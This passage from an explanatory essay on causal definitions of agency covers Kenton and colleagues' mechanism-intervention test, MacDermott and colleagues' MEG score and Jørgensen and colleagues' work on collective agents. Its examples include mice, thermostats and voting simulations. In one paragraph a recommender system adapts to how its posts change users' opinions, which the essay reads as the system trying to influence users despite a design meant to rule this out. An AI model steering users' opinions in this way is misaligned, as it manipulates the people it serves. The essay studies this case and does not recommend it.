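Kenton and colleagues turn this test into a procedure for identifying which variables in a set are decisions and which are utilities.

1. Find the arrows. For each pair of variables, hold all the others fixed, vary one of the pair and see whether the distribution of the other changes. Do this for mechanism variables as well as ordinary ones.
2. Find the terminal arrows. An arrow from the mechanism of W to the mechanism of V is terminal if V's mechanism still responds when W no longer affects anything else, but stops responding when V no longer affects anything.
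3. Wherever there is a terminal arrow from W's mechanism to V's, label V a decision and W a utility. Decisions and utilities that terminal arrows connect belong to the same agent.

On the ice, step 1 shows that the mouse's policy depends both on how slippery the ice is and on where the cheese usually is. Step 2 shows which of these matters for its own sake. If the experimenter hands out cheese at random wherever the mouse lands, the mouse no longer has a reason to adapt to the ice, so its position was only a means. Getting the cheese affects nothing further in the graph, so it has no later effects to disconnect. If the mouse's choice no longer affected where it landed, the mouse would stop adapting to the location of the cheese. The procedure therefore labels D a decision and U a utility.

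Kenton and colleagues prove that the procedure gives the right answer under five assumptions:

- Each connected group of decisions and utilities belongs to a single agent and contains at least one of each.
- Agents maximise expected utility after every mechanism intervention.
- An agent that is indifferent between several policies always picks among them in the same fixed order.
- Only decisions have mechanisms with terminal arrows pointing into them.
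- The experimenter can make any variable depend on its parents in any way that involves no randomness.

The assumption that agents always maximise is very strict. The mouse that goes to the cheese four times out of five violates it, even though MEG gives that mouse a positive score. Under weaker assumptions, the procedure can still find decisions, but it may also mislabel some other variables as decisions.

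### The path from a decision to a utility

The assumption about connected groups requires a path of arrows from each decision to a utility of the same agent. In the proof, the experimenter makes each variable on the path copy the one before it, so that the utility is 1 for one choice and 0 for another, then swaps the two utilities to make the agent switch. Without a path, changing the mechanisms cannot make one choice better than another, so an agent that breaks ties in a fixed order never switches. The procedure would then label its decision as an ordinary chance variable.

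Kenton and colleagues assume a connection that MacDermott and colleagues prove is necessary for a positive score. But Kenton and colleagues require only a path, not actual influence. Someone who presses a disconnected button in a lift scores zero for closing the doors on MacDermott and colleagues' measure. Kenton and colleagues' test could still identify that person as an agent with respect to the doors if the experiment included connecting the button.

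Kenton and colleagues also describe a kind of case that their assumption excludes. Suppose Anna fills one of two bird feeders every morning and wants a certain bird to land on the left one, near her window. The bird can't see which feeder is full before it lands, but it remembers earlier days. Her choice today doesn't affect where the bird lands today, but if she always fills the left feeder, the bird will learn to go there. The procedure mislabels both Anna's choice and the result she wants as chance variables. Her MEG for that result is zero if the decision is which feeder to fill today, but it can be positive if the decision is her policy, as in Newcomb's problem. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) defines "first mover rationality" for agents like Anna, who choose a policy on the assumption that others will adapt to it.

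### Telling a goal from a side effect

A mouse that always goes right, where the cheese always is, scores as high for leaving footprints there as for getting the cheese. Changing the environment can separate these two goals. Suppose the mouse leaves footprints only because the floor on the right is dusty. The experimenter can move the cheese to the left, or move the dust, and let the mouse learn what has changed.

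| Change | Mouse that wants cheese | Mouse that wants to leave footprints | Mouse with a habit of going right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | right | right | right |
| Cheese moves to the left | left | right | right |
| Dust moves to the left | right | left | right |

If the experimenter moves the cheese and the mouse follows it, the footprints were a side effect. If the mouse keeps to its old path, it may have wanted to leave footprints or may just have been following a habit, and the experimenter has to move the dust as well to find out which. The test can only compare goals that somebody has thought of and can separate. For example, if the cheese smelled of something else the mouse liked, moving the cheese would move the smell too, and the result would be the same whether the mouse wanted the cheese or the smell.

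The test can also reveal an aim that a causal graph seems to exclude. Kenton and colleagues give an example from earlier work, in which a recommender system chooses posts to maximise the number of clicks it predicts they will get. It bases this prediction on a model of the user's original opinions. The posts change those opinions, but the graph has no path from the changed opinions to the predicted clicks. This design was meant to keep the system from trying to change users' opinions.

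Whether it works depends on where the predictions come from. If the designers fitted them to past data, different user reactions to posts would have led to different predictions, and the system would have chosen different posts. The system therefore adapts to how its posts change opinions, which Kenton and colleagues interpret as trying to influence the user. They conclude that an analysis of incentives based on the graph alone is reliable only if nothing except decisions adapts to other mechanisms.

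### Opening the wall

Suppose glass walls keep a mouse from reaching a piece of cheese. Its score for getting the cheese is zero whatever it does. The experimenter then removes the walls. The mouse passes the test if it goes to the cheese and switches sides when the cheese does.

If the mouse behind the glass runs to the cheese on the first trial, it must already have been disposed to do so, because it has had no opportunity to learn. If it takes fifty trials, it may have acquired the goal during them. The procedure that Kenton and colleagues describe would treat both cases alike, because it measures policies after learning has finished.

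Even an immediate response shows only what the mouse would have done earlier if it had been able to reach the cheese, not that it was trying to reach it. If the mouse kept scratching at the glass, an experimenter could leave the walls in place, take away the cheese and see whether the scratching stops. If it did, that would be evidence that the mouse had been trying to reach the cheese, even though the scratching never affected whether it got the cheese.

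A lack of change is also hard to interpret. The mouse may not have noticed that the walls are gone. The rain dancer already believes, mistakenly, that dancing brings rain, so they would keep dancing in droughts if it really started to. A better experiment would make dancing prevent rain. A dancer who wanted rain during droughts would then stop dancing in them once they learned of the change.

MacDermott and colleagues say in their post that agency is relative to the variables in the model. If Mr Jones's sprinkler broke, he would have no agency in a model of just the sprinkler and the grass, but he might still be able to walk freely around his garden. The mouse has no agency with respect to the cheese in a model where the walls are permanent, but it may have some in a model where the experimenter can remove them.

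### Systems that adapt only when someone remakes them

The rock in the pipe fails the test, and so do some systems that we might describe as having goals. Kenton and colleagues imagine changing a heater so that it cools the room. A thermostat already on the wall will keep switching the heater on when the room is cold, which makes the room colder. If its designers had known about the change, they would have built it differently. By Kenton and colleagues' definition, the thermostat alone is therefore not an agent, but the thermostat together with the process that created it is.

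The same applies to most policies produced by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn reward. Once training ends and the policy is frozen, it doesn't adapt if its actions start to have different effects. Retraining it in the new environment would usually produce a different policy, so the agent is the training process and the policy together. Kenton and colleagues consider this an insight rather than a defect, because simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from whatever made them.

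MEG depends only on a policy's behaviour, so a thermostat or a frozen policy can score highly. Suppose a room is one degree too cold or one degree too warm, equally often, and a thermostat controls a heater that adds one degree. If the utility is minus the distance from the right temperature, the only optimal policy is to switch the heater on exactly when the room is cold. The thermostat does this, so it scores 0.69. If the heater starts to cool the room by one degree instead, the same behaviour becomes the worst possible, and the signed score falls to −0.69.

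The result also depends on which variables the model includes. In another example from Kenton and colleagues, a designer draws a blueprint for a thermometer, and the blueprint determines how accurate the thermometer's readings are. In a model with the blueprint, the thermometer and the accuracy, the blueprint is the decision and the accuracy is the utility. The thermometer becomes the decision if the blueprint is left out, or the utility if the accuracy is left out.

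### Objections to the test

MacDermott and colleagues present MEG partly as an improvement on this test, which two of them helped to develop. Their main objection is that nothing determines which variables are mechanisms. In their example, the position of the cheese is an ordinary variable that the mouse sees before it moves. A modeller could equally call it a mechanism that determines which move succeeds. The causal facts would be the same, but the procedure would find an agent only if the modeller chose the second label. Repeated trials partly answer this objection, because they let us distinguish a change that lasts for many trials from one that lasts for a single trial. But a mouse that sees the cheese can respond within a single trial, so this distinction doesn't always match what an agent can adapt to.

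They also object that the procedure gives a yes-or-no answer, whereas goal-directedness comes in degrees. Adaptation doesn't have to be judged that way. In their post, MacDermott and colleagues suggest measuring how quickly a system adapts, how well it performs after a change, and how many kinds of change it can handle. For example, a person can adapt to cold quickly by putting on a coat, while a species may take thousands of generations to grow warmer fur.

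Another objection is that the procedure is impractical. Checking for every possible arrow could take 640 different set-ups even in the simple case of the ice example with no randomness in the mechanisms. Kenton and colleagues note that more efficient methods exist, but the mouse still needs enough trials to learn in any set-up that tests for adaptation. MEG can be calculated by running policies in a single environment, though MacDermott and colleagues expect this calculation to become difficult in large environments too.

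### Scores that hold in only one environment

MacDermott and colleagues say the main drawback of MEG is that a score may not generalise beyond the situations in which it was measured. Two almost identical policies can get very different scores if a single difference in their choices leads them into different situations.

For example, suppose a mouse first chooses between two rooms and then makes ten moves. In the left room, it sees which side has cheese before each move and gets the cheese if it goes there. In the right room, it gets cheese half the time wherever it goes. Two mice would both follow the cheese every time in the left room, but one chooses the left room and the other chooses the right. The first mouse scores 11 · log 2 = 7.62. The second gets as much cheese as a random mouse would, so it scores zero.

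MacDermott and colleagues suggest that calculating MEG under interventions might solve this problem. A true goal would keep predicting behaviour after the environment changed, but a spurious one would not. They leave the extension to future work, and there seems to be no published version yet.

Scoring each environment separately would not be enough. On the ice, a mouse that always goes right scores 0.69 whether the cheese is usually on the right or usually on the left, because MEG gives the same score for avoiding cheese as for pursuing it. One could instead require a single utility function and a single β to predict the mouse in both environments. The table shows the results when each environment accounts for half the trials.

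| Mouse | Cheese usually on the right | Cheese usually on the left | Both, with a single β |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adapts to where the cheese usually is | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Always goes right | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 |

This version treats the cheese's usual position as something the mouse knows, so the modeller doesn't need a separate category of mechanisms. The influence requirement still holds in each environment. If glass walls block the mouse in half the trials and it always goes to the cheese in the other half, its score is 0.35, all of which comes from the trials without walls. The modeller would still have to decide which environments to include and how to weight them.

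### Groups that behave like one agent

Jørgensen and colleagues use mechanism variables to work out when several agents together behave like a single agent. They call a variable an agent for a given utility function if its policy is a best response in every context, where a context is a setting of all the other mechanisms. Every variable is an agent for a constant utility function, but they point out that this gives no meaningful prediction. They therefore call an agent non-trivial only if its policy differs between at least two contexts.

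That condition doesn't imply influence. Suppose someone takes an umbrella on cloudy days, but leaves it at home once they learn that it leaks. Their policy differs between contexts, and since umbrellas don't affect rain, every policy is a best response for someone who wants rain. By this definition, the person is a non-trivial agent for rain. Kenton and colleagues rule this out by assuming that agents break ties in a fixed order, because someone who cared only about rain would have no reason to change their policy when the umbrella leaked.

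To decide whether a group is an agent, Jørgensen and colleagues compare a detailed model of its members with a simpler one that treats the group as a unit. The simpler model is valid if corresponding interventions have the same results in both. They apply this to a puzzle from Kenton and colleagues about a learning system in which a critic predicts the reward for each action and an actor takes the action with the highest prediction. The actor's utility is the predicted reward and the critic's is the accuracy of its prediction, so neither part directly pursues the reward. If the environment changes but the critic's predictions stay fixed, the actor doesn't adapt. When the critic updates its predictions, the actor changes its action, and Jørgensen and colleagues prove that a single agent maximising the true reward is a valid model of the whole system.

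Conversely, a group can't be a non-trivial agent if none of its members ever changes its policy in response to other mechanisms. The proof requires that the simpler model preserve all the detail in what the group observes, and that every possible change to the simpler model correspond to a change in the detailed model.

In a simulation, five countries with 1,000 citizens in total voted on how much to pollute. Jørgensen and colleagues changed the citizens' preferences and tried to predict the results by treating each country as an agent. They trained a neural network on 1,000 such changes to adjust each country's utility function, then tested it on 500 more. The baseline always predicted the original pollution levels.

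| Voting rule | Average error of the model | Average error of the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Payments that make honest voting worthwhile | 0.062 | 1.254 |
| Median vote | 0.142 | 1.248 |
| One citizen, drawn at random, decides | 5.077 | 4.645 |

This combines the two approaches by measuring how well a goal predicts behaviour across interventions. But the low errors are weaker evidence of agency than they seem. Under the simulation's formula, for any set of pollution levels, there are utility functions that would lead the countries to choose it. A flexible enough network could therefore fit any rule that predictably turns preferences into pollution levels, whether or not the countries act like agents. The network fails on the random rule because the result depends on which citizen is drawn.
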